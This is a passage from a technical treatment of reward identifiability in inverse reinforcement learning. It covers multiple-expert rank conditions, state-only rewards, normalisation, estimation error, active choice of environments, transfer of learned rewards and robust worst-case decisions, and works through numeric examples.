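The same holds for transition probabilities. Suppose the commuter earns −2,000 if the bicycle stays sound and 8,010 if it wears out. With a 20 per cent chance of wear the average is 2, and with a 21 per cent chance it is about 102. Requiring the reward to depend only on state and action rules out this example, but the problem remains. Potential shaping with a potential of 10,000 for a worn bicycle is harmless if the analyst has the right probabilities. If the discount factor is 0.9, getting the chance of wear wrong by one percentage point leaves an error of 90.

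### Can assumptions about the demonstrator restore identification?

These theorems describe the worst case, so a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee for a model, even if both rewards are implausible, like one in which a commuter earns 8,010 from wear. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding such rewards in advance can work. For example, if the true reward is probably sparse and the algorithm looks for sparse rewards, robustness within the sparse family is enough to make a correct inference probable.

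They also show that a restriction can succeed for an uninteresting reason. If only one transition has a non-zero reward, a wrong discount factor does not affect the inferred optimal policies, because the discount factor never affects which policies are optimal for rewards of this kind. A useful restriction has to remove the dangerous pairs while keeping the true reward, and the analyst cannot confirm that the true reward has been kept from behaviour that fits either way.

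Another option is to use better models of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate cite work that allows for attitudes to risk, and work that replaces exponential discounting with an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of human biases caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This is encouraging because the worst-case theorems do not rule out that a better model brings no improvement. Learning the behavioural model from data has been less successful. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model and the reward in separate steps and reported serious practical difficulties.

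Some of these assumptions can be tested. Abbring and Daljord show that exclusion restrictions limit which choices an agent could make, so data can contradict them, and a state-only reward is testable for the same reason. The assumption that the agent seeks high reward rather than low is not testable, because an agent that maximises a reward behaves the same in every environment as one that minimises its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst must bring in some untestable assumptions from outside the data. Few people would dispute that a commuter who repairs a bicycle wants it repaired. It is much harder to settle by common sense whether the commuter's discount factor is 0.9 or 0.89, and the inferred reward can depend just as heavily on that.

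## What extra data or assumptions make the reward identifiable?

Observing a soft-optimal policy over an infinite horizon determines the reward except for one free number per state. An analyst can fix these numbers by observing someone with the same reward in a second setting, or by ruling out most rewards in advance.

### Two experts with one reward

Suppose two soft-optimal experts share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. Mark everything that belongs to the second expert with a tilde. Each expert's policy and state values determine the reward, and the two results must agree for every state and action:

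$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_P[V(s')\mid s,a]=\lambda\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s)+\tilde V(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\tilde P}[\tilde V(s')\mid s,a].$$

The observer knows both policies, so the only unknowns are V and Ṽ, which each have one entry per state. Each state-action pair gives one equation, so a grid with 25 cells and four actions gives 100 equations in 50 unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward shifts each expert's values by a constant.

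Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if no other freedom remains. Formally, whenever two functions of the state satisfy

$$w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_P[w(s')\mid s,a]=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\tilde P}[\tilde w(s')\mid s,a]\quad\text{for all } s,a,$$

at least one of them must be constant. They prove that for such a pair, either no reward fits both policies or the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

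The infinite-horizon stay-or-move problem shows how this works. An impatient expert with a discount factor of 0.5 stays with probability 0.61 in L and 0.93 in R. A patient expert with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.8 stays with probability 0.47 in L and 0.96 in R. Let d be the amount by which R is worth more than L to the impatient expert, and d̃ the same amount for the patient one. Both policies must imply the same difference between staying in L and moving from L, so

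$$0.43+0.5\,d=-0.13+0.8\,\tilde d .$$

They must also imply the same difference between staying in R and staying in L, so

$$0.43+0.5\,d=0.72+0.2\,\tilde d .$$

(The left sides are equal because both differences happen to be 1.) The solution is d ≈ 1.14 and d̃ ≈ 1.41, which gives the true rewards up to a constant.

The equations for moving from R add no new unknowns, so we can use them to check the assumption that both experts share a reward. Under that assumption, the log odds of staying, summed over L and R, must be the same for both experts. Here both sums are 3. If they differed, no shared reward would fit. The match doesn't prove that the reward is shared, since two experts with different rewards could also have the same sum.

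Two different settings are not always enough to identify the reward. Suppose a third expert has a discount factor of 0.625 and acts in the slippery version of the problem, where actions have only 0.8 times as much effect on where the expert ends up. Because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, this expert behaves exactly like the impatient one whatever the rewards are, so someone who observes both learns no more than they would from observing one.

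### A rank test

Checking the definition of a value-distinguishing pair directly is awkward, and Cao and colleagues did not do so in their experiments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and let k be the number of actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

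$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma P_{a_1} & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma P_{a_k} & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1 .$$

The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value, and the required rank is 2|S| − 1 because the harmless constant remains undetermined. A third expert adds another |S| columns and raises the required rank to 3|S| − 1.

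Rolland and colleagues drew random transition matrices with 18 states and five actions, and all 100 trials gave the required rank of 35. Their 100-cell grid also met the rank requirement. In one version, two experts had the same discount factor, but random moves replaced the chosen one 40 per cent of the time for one expert and 20 per cent for the other. In another, the experts shared an environment and differed only in their discount factors.

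Rolland and colleagues suggest that the data could also come from a single expert observed before and after the environment changes, provided that the reward stays the same and the expert adapts. For example, an economist might observe a firm before and after its tax rules change.

Some ambiguity remains however many experts are observed. This happens when the state includes an exogenous variable, which is a part of the state that evolves by itself, like the weather. If the commuter's state includes whether it is raining, the reward could include a penalty for rainy mornings that is the same for riding and repairing. This penalty never affects behaviour, because no action changes the chance of rain. That is true for every discount factor and every climate, so Rolland and colleagues conclude that the reward is not identifiable. Behaviour can still reveal how rain changes the commuter's preference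 between the bicycle and the bus.

The test case is a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, which fluctuates independently of the firm's choices. With 400 states, two experts would have to produce a rank of 799 to leave only one free number in the reward. The actual rank was 552, which leaves 248.

### Experts who always choose the best action

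An expert who always takes the best action reveals which action is better but not by how much, so the observer needs more than two settings. Amin and Singh study this case for rewards that depend only on the state. They assume at first that the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, and their method has three steps:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, within each pair, which state to remain in. Drop the states it rejects and repeat until only the best state is left.
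2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for ever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α by binary search until the agent is close to indifferent.

If the best state has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0, a state's reward is 1 − α at the point of indifference. The searches for different states run side by side in the same environment. With 100 states and a target accuracy of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 environments. The number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the accuracy.

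This determines the reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. Cao and colleagues also recover the scale and allow the reward to depend on the action, but they need to know λ and the exact probability of every action.

Few experimenters can choose any transition probabilities they like, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One cell has reward 10, five have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. They tried inferring the reward from a single maze, using 100 different mazes and ten settings of a standard heuristic for picking a reward. Even the best combination of maze and setting had an average error above 5 in the worst-estimated cell.

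### Rewards that depend only on the state

Restricting the reward to the state can make a single soft-optimal expert sufficient. The actions in a state then differ only in where they lead, so

$$\lambda\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s)\big)=\gamma\big(\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,b]\big).$$

The policy determines V except for changes whose expected value at the next step is the same for every action. Cao and colleagues prove that if some state-only reward fits the policy, it is identifiable up to a constant exactly when constants are the only such changes. In terms of matrices, with b as a reference action,

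$$\bigcap_{a}\ker(P_a-P_b)=\{c\,\mathbf 1: c\in\mathbb R\}.$$

Here ker denotes the kernel, the set of vectors that a matrix maps to zero. The discount factor must be positive, because an agent with a discount factor of zero would ignore where its actions lead.

In the earlier stay-or-move example, where being in R earns 2 more than being in L, an observer can recover that difference by dividing the log odds of staying in R by the discount factor.

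Rolland and colleagues point out that the same kernel condition decides whether two experts with different discount factors in one environment identify an unrestricted reward. Suppose that changing the two experts' values by D and D̃ changes the reward in the same way:

$$D(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[D(s')\mid s,a]=\tilde D(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\mathbb E[\tilde D(s')\mid s,a].$$

Comparing two actions shows that the expected value of γD − γ̃D̃ at the next step does not depend on the action, so under the kernel condition γD − γ̃D̃ is constant. The equation then implies that D − D̃ is also constant, and because the discount factors differ, D must be constant. In such an environment, an analyst who assumes that actions do not affect the reward does not need a second expert.

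Cao and colleagues also give a version that is easier to check on a diagram. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The domain is reward-decomposable if all its states are linked. If transitions are deterministic, a state-only reward is identifiable exactly when the domain is reward-decomposable. The same holds for random transitions if every state has enough independent actions, as in their simpler finite-horizon condition. This result makes precise a condition from the 2018 paper that introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

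The three-state domain from the finite-horizon results fails this test, although its graph is aperiodic. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. No state leads both to A and to somewhere else, so A is not linked to B or C. The agent always goes to A straight after B and can reach A only from B, so adding 1 to the reward in B and subtracting 1/γ from the reward in A leaves behaviour unchanged. With five decisions, the observer could rule this change out by seeing what the agent does when it has no time left to get from B to A, but with an infinite horizon the agent always has time.

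Reward-decomposability does not make the reward identifiable in every domain. Cao and colleagues' counterexample is an agent with only one action, which can lead to any state. All states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so watching it reveals nothing about its reward. The same problem arises with two actions that have identical next-state probabilities.

The restriction to state-only rewards also has to be true, and data can only partly test it. In the stay-or-move problem, a state-only reward always makes the log odds of staying in L and in R add up to zero. Under the original rewards they add up to 3, so the data refute the restriction. But suppose the agent earns 1 whenever it arrives in R, whether by staying there or by moving from L. This reward depends on the action, yet with a discount factor of 0.5 it produces the same policy as a reward of 2 for being in R. An analyst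 who assumed a state-only reward would therefore fit the policy perfectly but infer the wrong reward.

### Features and simplicity

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features works in a similar way. Shehab and colleagues keep only the policy-preserving reward changes that the features can express. In their walled grid, the distances to the burger joint and the charging station restored identifiability because no weighted sum of them changes the rewards along the left wall alone.

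Recovery was exact in three of the four placements. In the fourth, the behaviour determines the reward only up to a constant. This happens only if some combination of the two features is the same in every cell, which requires the landmarks to be in opposite corners. In a 5 by 5 grid, the horizontal and vertical steps from any cell to two opposite corners always add up to eight, so increasing both landmarks' weights equally lowers the reward of every cell by the same amount.

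Assuming that the reward depends only on known features can also make it identifiable when there are exogenous variables. In the model of the firm, the true reward is the firm's output, plus its capital after depreciation, minus its investment. Rolland and colleagues show that an analyst who knows that only these quantities matter can recover the three weights exactly from two experts. This assumption rules out the possibility that the firm also values productivity for its own sake.

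Shehab and colleagues (2025) study rewards that can change at every decision, and assume either that the reward rarely changes or that it is built from few features. Under the first assumption, their algorithm works backwards from the last decision, extending an interval for as long as one fixed reward can explain the policy, then starting a new one. They prove that this always finds a reward with the fewest possible changes, in polynomial time.

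Under the second assumption, the analyst does not need to know the features. If each time step's reward is a column of a matrix, the number of features is the rank of the matrix. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the analyst minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead, which usually gives a low rank. Even a correct solution does not identify the features, because the same rewards can be split into features and weights in infinitely many ways.

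Neither assumption follows from the behaviour. A reward with the fewest changes is the true one only if the agent's preferences changed as rarely as the data allow. Even then, several rewards may have the same number of changes.

### What a normalisation does

Without a second expert or a credible restriction, an analyst can still fix the free numbers with a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one action, the anchor action, to zero in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Using an anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes that action.

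The table applies three normalisations to the impatient expert in the stay-or-move problem. All three rewards produce exactly the same policy.

| Normalisation | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving earns 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| staying earns 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| the two actions average 0 in each state | 0.375 | −0.375 | 1.125 | −1.125 |

A normalisation selects a reward without showing that it is the agent's true reward. If we set the reward for moving to zero, the agent appears to like staying in L. If we instead set the reward for staying to zero, it appears indifferent between staying in L and moving, and averse to leaving R. These are different accounts of what the agent wants, and only the analyst's choice of normalisation decides between them.

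Observing a second expert with a higher discount factor could distinguish the rewards in the top row from those in the middle row. At a discount factor of 0.8, an agent would stay in L 47 per cent of the time with the top row's rewards and 71 per cent of the time with the middle row's.

Sometimes there is a substantive reason to set the anchor action's reward to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues mention an outside option, such as buying nothing, which could plausibly give no immediate reward. The zero is then a factual assumption about the agent. It has to hold in every state, because if the anchor action's true reward varied between states, it would distort the rewards inferred for all the other actions.

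### Conditioning

All these results assume that the observer knows the policies and transition probabilities exactly. If these are estimated, the error in the reward depends on the conditioning of the equations, which is how sensitive their solution is to small changes in the inputs. For two experts, Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this by dividing the largest singular value of the linear system by the second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the policies.) If this ratio is large, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

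In the example with an impatient and a patient expert, solving for d involves dividing by the difference between their discount factors. Suppose the estimated log probability that the patient expert stays in R is off by 0.01, which is about one percentage point in the probability. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, this changes d by about 0.03. With 0.5 and 0.51, it changes d by about 0.5, and the inferred advantage of staying in L over moving is off by about 0.25 when the true advantage is 1.

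The observer needs to see the patient expert make about 440 decisions in R to estimate that log probability with a standard error of 0.01. If the discount factors were 0.5 and 0.51, it would take about 275,000 decisions to keep the error in d equally small. The theorem applies equally to both pairs of experts, because both are value-distinguishing.

The rank test has a related weakness. Random errors tend to raise the rank of a matrix, so estimated transition probabilities can make an unidentifiable reward look identifiable. In a finite sample from the investment model, for example, productivity would seem to respond slightly to the firm's investment. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a safety margin. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the reward is certain to be identifiable when the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds

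$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma,\tilde\gamma).$$

With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, the singular value must exceed about 2.5 times ε. The error ε shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

Restrictions on the reward can need even more data. In their 2025 experiments, Shehab and colleagues used a 5 by 5 grid with 50 decisions and a reward that changed five times. With the exact policy, their algorithm found all five changes. With estimated policies, the number it found depended on the number of trajectories:

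| Trajectories | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With less data, more policies are consistent with the estimates, and one of them usually fits a simpler reward. The data requirement is high partly because the confidence level for the estimated policy is very cautious, at 99.99 per cent, and partly because a small error in the probability of a rare action greatly changes the inferred reward.

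### Choosing the environments

An analyst who can influence where the expert acts can choose environments that make the equations well conditioned. Two papers from 2026 study this choice.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher who knows the reward and wants to convey it to a learner with as few examples as possible. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and each example shows the learner that one trajectory is better than another. The comparison depends only on how the features of the two trajectories differ. If all the trajectories in an environment have the same amount of some feature, no comparison there reveals its weight. The paper proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave an ambiguity that a second environment would resolve.

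Their method lists every comparison that the available environments can provide. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most comparisons not yet covered, then picks examples within the chosen environments in the same way. In tests on 6 by 6 grids, learners taught this way lost no reward in new grids. A teacher who spread the same number of examples evenly over the environments did worse with every type of feedback. For demonstrations, the two teachers used a similar number of environments, 4.3 and 5.2 on average, so the gain did not come from using more of them.

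This teacher needs the true reward to choose the examples, so the results indicate how much a good choice of environments could help, but not how an observer could make that choice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses how the observer can choose, for soft-optimal experts with a finite horizon. The observer knows the features and the temperature but not the weights. In each round, it picks one environment from a fixed list and watches the expert act there.

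The algorithm compares environments using the curvature of the expert's optimal value as a function of the weights, which plays the same role as the Fisher information matrix did earlier. The curvature is high in directions that can be estimated from a few demonstrations, and zero in directions that are unidentifiable in that environment. Adding up the curvature over past rounds shows which directions the data still determine poorly. The algorithm first cycles through the whole list of environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then always picks the environment that would add the most information in the directions where little has accumulated.

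Villin and colleagues bound the loss of the policies that the learned reward produces. After the initial cycle, the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on the length of the list, whereas their bound for an observer who keeps cycling through all the environments gets worse as the list grows. The guarantee covers only the policies, so the reward itself can still contain errors that don't matter in any of the listed environments.

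Tests of the algorithm used sets of 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three goals. A version that skipped the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as constant cycling did with 100. The theorem does not cover this version, and the length of the initial cycle that the theorem requires depends on the unknown reward. In a separate test with ten environments that all revealed the same part of the reward, choosing among them brought no advantage.

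The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert in an open maze with no reachable goal moves at random, so an observer can infer that all the cells the expert can reach have the same reward. The observer would learn nothing from an optimal expert in the same maze, because every action would be equally good.

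## Must a reward be identified before it is used in a new environment?

How much of a reward an observer needs to recover depends on what the reward will be used for. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, data are sufficient for a given use if every reward in the feasible set leads to the same result.

Reproducing behaviour in the same environment requires the least information about the reward. If the agent is soft-optimal, every feasible reward produces the observed policy, so an analyst can use any of them, or copy the policy without inferring a reward. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are also enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons of trajectories are the exception, because a ranking alone doesn't determine whether a gamble is worth taking.

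Predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires more. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the taxes had varied little, past data could not show how buyers would react to lower ones. Economists instead inferred buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high taxes and simulated how they would behave under alternative taxes. The data determine such a prediction only if all feasible rewards lead to the same behaviour after the change.

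Interpreting the reward itself requires strong identifiability, at least for claims about single states and actions. Even then, because the constant is unknown, an observer cannot tell whether an agent enjoys an activity or merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

### One choice, two rewards

Suppose an agent in state s has two actions. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to X, and action b gives a reward of 0 and leads to Y. The agent then stays in X or Y forever and receives no further reward. The discount factor is 0.9. Potential shaping with a potential of 10 at Y and 0 elsewhere gives a second reward function that fits the same behaviour.

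| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a | 1 | 1 |
| Taking b | 0 | 9 |
| Each step in X | 0 | 0 |
| Each step in Y | 0 | −1 |
| Discounted total for a | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted total for b, if it leads to Y | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total for b, if it leads to X | 0 | 9 |

As long as b leads to Y, a is better by 1 under both rewards, and a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 takes a in 73 per cent of choices. If b leads to X instead, a is still better by 1 under the true reward, but b is better by 8 under the shaped one. An analyst who used the shaped reward would predict that the agent takes a only about once in 3,000 choices. The shaped reward also misrepresents the agent as liking b and disliking being in Y.

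We can calculate the error for any change in the transition probabilities. Let P be the old probabilities, P′ the new ones, and D the function of the state that generates the difference h between two feasible rewards. Then

$$h(s,a)=\Big(D(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{P'}[D(s')\mid s,a]\Big)+\gamma\Big(\mathbb E_{P'}[D(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb E_{P}[D(s')\mid s,a]\Big).$$

The first bracket is potential shaping in the new environment, so it does not affect behaviour there. Any error comes from the second bracket, which is the discounted change in the expected value of D at the next state. In the example, D is −10 in Y and 0 elsewhere, so redirecting b to X creates an error of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

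A smaller change creates a smaller error. If b still leads to Y with probability p and otherwise to X, the error is 9(1 − p). The shaped reward ranks the actions wrongly only if b leads to X more than one time in nine.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The problem is worse if the reward can depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. As long as b always leads to Y, the observer learns nothing about the reward for taking b and arriving in X, which could be arbitrarily large.

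Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this (Theorem 4.2). Let r be the true reward and choose any function L of the state and action. Some reward r̂ differs from r only by successor-state redistribution in the old environment, and yet satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim P'(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat r(s,a,s')\big]=L(s,a)$$

for every state-action pair whose next-state probabilities have changed.

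For each such pair, the rewards for its possible outcomes must have the right average under the old probabilities and an average of L under the new ones. These two linear equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never proportional to each other. In the earlier bicycle example, one extra percentage point of wear raised the average reward from 2 to about 102. Other rewards for the two outcomes could have kept the old average at 2 and produced any other new average.

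The theorem applies to any method that learns from a policy, or from anything else that can be calculated from Q-values. A common case is learning a reward in a simulator for use in the real world. If the simulator's probabilities are slightly wrong everywhere, the data do not limit the average rewards that the learnt reward implies in the real world.

This result requires a reward that can vary with the next state. If the family contains only functions of state and action, redistribution changes nothing and only potential shaping remains. In a 25-cell grid with four actions, Theorem 4.2 allows up to 100 independent errors, one for each state-action pair. Shaping allows at most 24, because D has one value per cell and adding a constant to D creates no error.

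### Transfer without full identification

Some changes of environment create no error even when the reward is not identifiable. Rolland and colleagues ask when the behaviour of two soft-optimal experts with the same reward is enough to predict a third expert in another environment. They prove that every reward that fits the first two experts gives the right policy for the third exactly when observing the third would not narrow the feasible set further (Theorem 11).

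An analyst can check this without observing the third expert by comparing the ranks of the matrices in the identifiability test for two experts and for three. The third expert adds |S| unknown state values. If the rank also rises by |S|, the number of free quantities in the reward stays the same, and every reward that fits both observed experts gives an optimal policy in the third environment. If the rank rises by more, at least one of those rewards gives a suboptimal policy there.

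The commuter's penalty for rainy mornings is an example. No number of experts can reveal it, but an analyst does not need to know it to predict what the commuter would do in a wetter climate, because no action affects the weather.

Rolland and colleagues test this on a grid where wind pushes the agent and the state includes the wind's direction. After they had observed four experts under different wind distributions, observing more added no information. The reward was still not identifiable, but the one they learnt gave the right policy for any other wind distribution. The reward is not identifiable in their model of a firm either, but a reward learnt from two experts still predicted the behaviour of a third, whose productivity shocks had a standard deviation 15 times the larger of the first two experts' values.

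Predictions about a different discount factor can work in the same way. Two experts with different discount factors in one environment are enough to predict a third with any other discount factor, provided that one action commutes with all the others. Two actions commute if taking them in either order gives the same probabilities of ending up in each state. An action that always leaves the state unchanged meets this condition.

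### How different the training environments must be

These successes depend on the kind of change the analyst expects. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites their 2023 result that identifying a reward up to a constant is both necessary and sufficient for it to transfer exactly to some environment and all small variations of it. The wind and investment results are consistent with this because only something outside the agent's control changed in those tests. If the commuter could choose between jobs in a wet town and a dry one, the unknown penalty for rain would matter.

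The 2023 work also covers constrained problems, in which the agent must keep a quantity such as average speed within a limit. A limit can make the reward ambiguous in ways that potential shaping does not. A driver whose average speed is always at the permitted maximum may want to go slightly faster or much faster. Increasing the reward for speed would not change the driver's behaviour under the current limit, so we cannot predict from that behaviour what the driver would do under a looser one.

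Even when two environments identify the reward up to a constant, small errors in fitting the reward can make it transfer very badly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with none, and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is the unrewarded one with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the unrewarded state raises it by a small amount β.

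Any β above zero satisfies the rank condition for identifiability. But if β is tiny, both experts act almost at random, and the negative of the true reward explains their behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment where actions do determine the next state, an agent that optimises this negative reward loses about 4.8 in discounted reward plus entropy. For comparison, receiving the reward at every step would give a total of 10.

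Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that potential shaping can produce form a subspace. Any two of these subspaces share the constants, so the smallest angle between them is always zero. The second principal angle, θ₂, measures how close they come to sharing another direction. If the learnt reward makes both experts optimal to within ε, its loss in any environment is at most

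$$\frac{\varepsilon}{C\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where C depends on the domain, the reward family and the entropy bonus. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. In a windy grid with one expert facing a north wind and one an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle, and the learnt reward then transferred better to a south wind.

The bound is much too loose to guarantee good performance in practice. For the usual entropy bonus, 1/C includes the factor exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. According to the paper, the bound covers the worst case and might be improved.

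With one expert, they guarantee only approximate transfer to similar environments. The bound then depends on the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and on how far apart two rewards in the family can be. Similarly, the error in the earlier example grew with the chance that b missed Y and with the size of the potential.

Villin and colleagues find a similar limit with many training environments. They split the loss in a new environment into a part that shrinks with more demonstrations and a part due to aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals. Only a different set of environments can reduce the second part.

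In their tests, a reward learnt in one environment could transfer worse than a copied policy. They used random environments with 20 states and five actions, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. When the ten training environments were about equally different from one another, copying the policy from one of them gave a worst loss of 0.15, learning a reward from one gave 0.18, and learning a reward by cycling through all ten gave 0.03. The usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore holds only if the training environments resolve enough of the ambiguity about the reward.

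### Counterfactuals in econometrics

Economists call a prediction under changed conditions a counterfactual. In 2021, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues studied which counterfactuals the data determine when payoffs are not identifiable. Rawat and Rust quote the study's conclusion that predictions of behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the assumptions used to pick a reward, but that important classes of counterfactuals are robust to those assumptions.

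The example with a and b shows both cases. The table gives the advantage of b over a after various changes.

| Change | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 |
| the agent receives an extra 2 for taking b | 1 | 1 |
| the immediate reward for b halves | −1 | −5.5 |
| b leads to X | −1 | 8 |
| the discount factor falls to 0.5 | −1 | 7 |

The fixed payment is safe because it adds the same known amount to every feasible reward. The rewards still differ only by potential shaping, and the environment is the same, so they predict the same behaviour. The agent's gain is also the same under each reward. If the agent simply maximises reward, the payment raises the value of being in s from 1 to 2 under both. Removing an action is safe for the same reason.

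Halving the reward for b is unsafe because it also halves b's shaping term but leaves the matching term in Y unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same factor would preserve the match.

A tax can therefore be easier to analyse than a change in the transition probabilities, but only if the analyst knows how much the agent values money in the units of the reward. The tax must also leave the transition probabilities unchanged. A car tax may change them if it affects the resale prices that buyers expect.

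*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that normalising one action's payoff to zero is harmless in static models but not in dynamic ones. In a dynamic model, the normalisation does not change the predicted effect of a fixed payment, but it can make predictions badly wrong when the transition probabilities change.

Even a safe counterfactual depends on the assumed decision rule. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that the analyst uses the assumed distribution of hidden shocks twice, first to infer payoffs and then to solve the changed problem. In the example, the softmax rule predicts that the payment raises the share of agents taking b from 27 to 73 per cent. If the difference between the two actions' shocks were normal with the same variance, the original choices would imply that a is better by 1.12 instead of 1, and the predicted share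 would be 69 per cent.

### Choosing for the worst case

If the feasible rewards disagree about the new environment, an analyst still has to decide what to do. Most algorithms pick one feasible reward and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the decision whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest. Let F be the feasible set and L(r, x) the loss from decision x if r is the true reward. The robust choice solves

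$$\min_x\;\max_{r\in F}\;L(r,x).$$

The decision x could be a policy for a new environment, a numerical prediction or a reward. The minimum is also useful because it measures how much loss the remaining ambiguity could cause. If that loss is too high, the analyst needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Lazzati and Metelli contrast this with the all-or-nothing test of Skalse and colleagues. Suppose there are three actions and two feasible rewards. The first reward gives the actions 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The rewards disagree about the best action, so the data fail the test. But always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Taking it 10 times in 11, and the second action otherwise, reduces the worst loss to about 0.09. (The paper suggests mixing the two equally, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward.)

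The robust choice depends heavily on which rewards the analyst considers possible. In the example where b now leads to X, suppose the analyst knows that X gives no reward and that the potential at Y is between 0 and 10. Always taking a could lose 8, while always taking b could lose at most 1. The robust policy takes b eight times in nine, although a is better under the true reward. If the potential could be as low as −10, the robust policy would take a five times in nine and could lose 4.4. With no limit on the potential, every policy would have an unbounded worst-case loss.

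Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm for one task, estimating how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. It finds the largest and smallest differences that any feasible reward implies and returns their midpoint, so the error is at most half the gap between them. The algorithm can combine demonstrations from imperfect experts with comparisons of trajectories or policies.

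In one example, a driver named Alice values three kinds of object on a road. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, were consistent with any difference in value between two driving policies from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm estimated the difference as 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not settle which policy Alice preferred.

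If the analyst wants a single reward to use later, the robust choice, which minimises the worst-case error, may lie outside the feasible set. With two feasible rewards and ordinary distance as the loss, for example, it is the point halfway between them, which may not fit the observed behaviour. The analyst should therefore not read it as an account of what the agent wants.

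## How are these notions used to judge inverse reinforcement learning methods?

An analyst can judge a method for inferring rewards by asking five questions in order:

1. Which domain, horizon, learning objective and family of rewards does the method assume?
2. Is the resulting model proper? If trajectory-equivalent rewards can produce different behaviour, trajectory totals are the wrong thing to compare.
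3. What would perfect knowledge of the behaviour determine? It could be comparisons between trajectories, comparisons between single state-action pairs, or less.
4. Which of the rewards that fit does the method return, and what selects it?
5. Does the intended use depend on anything that the behaviour leaves open?

Everything up to identifiability depends only on the model, so the analyst can settle it before collecting data.

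### Judging a maze before the mice run

For example, Kim and colleagues describe a maze for mice, and their advice to let the mouse stand still follows from the theorems alone.

In a small maze, three dead-end arms lead off a central junction. One arm holds cheese, one a scent and one a trap. A mouse starts at the junction and has to move at every step, so there are six rewards to learn, one for entering each arm and one for leaving it. If the mouse is soft-optimal and its moves always succeed, the model is proper and weakly identifiable.

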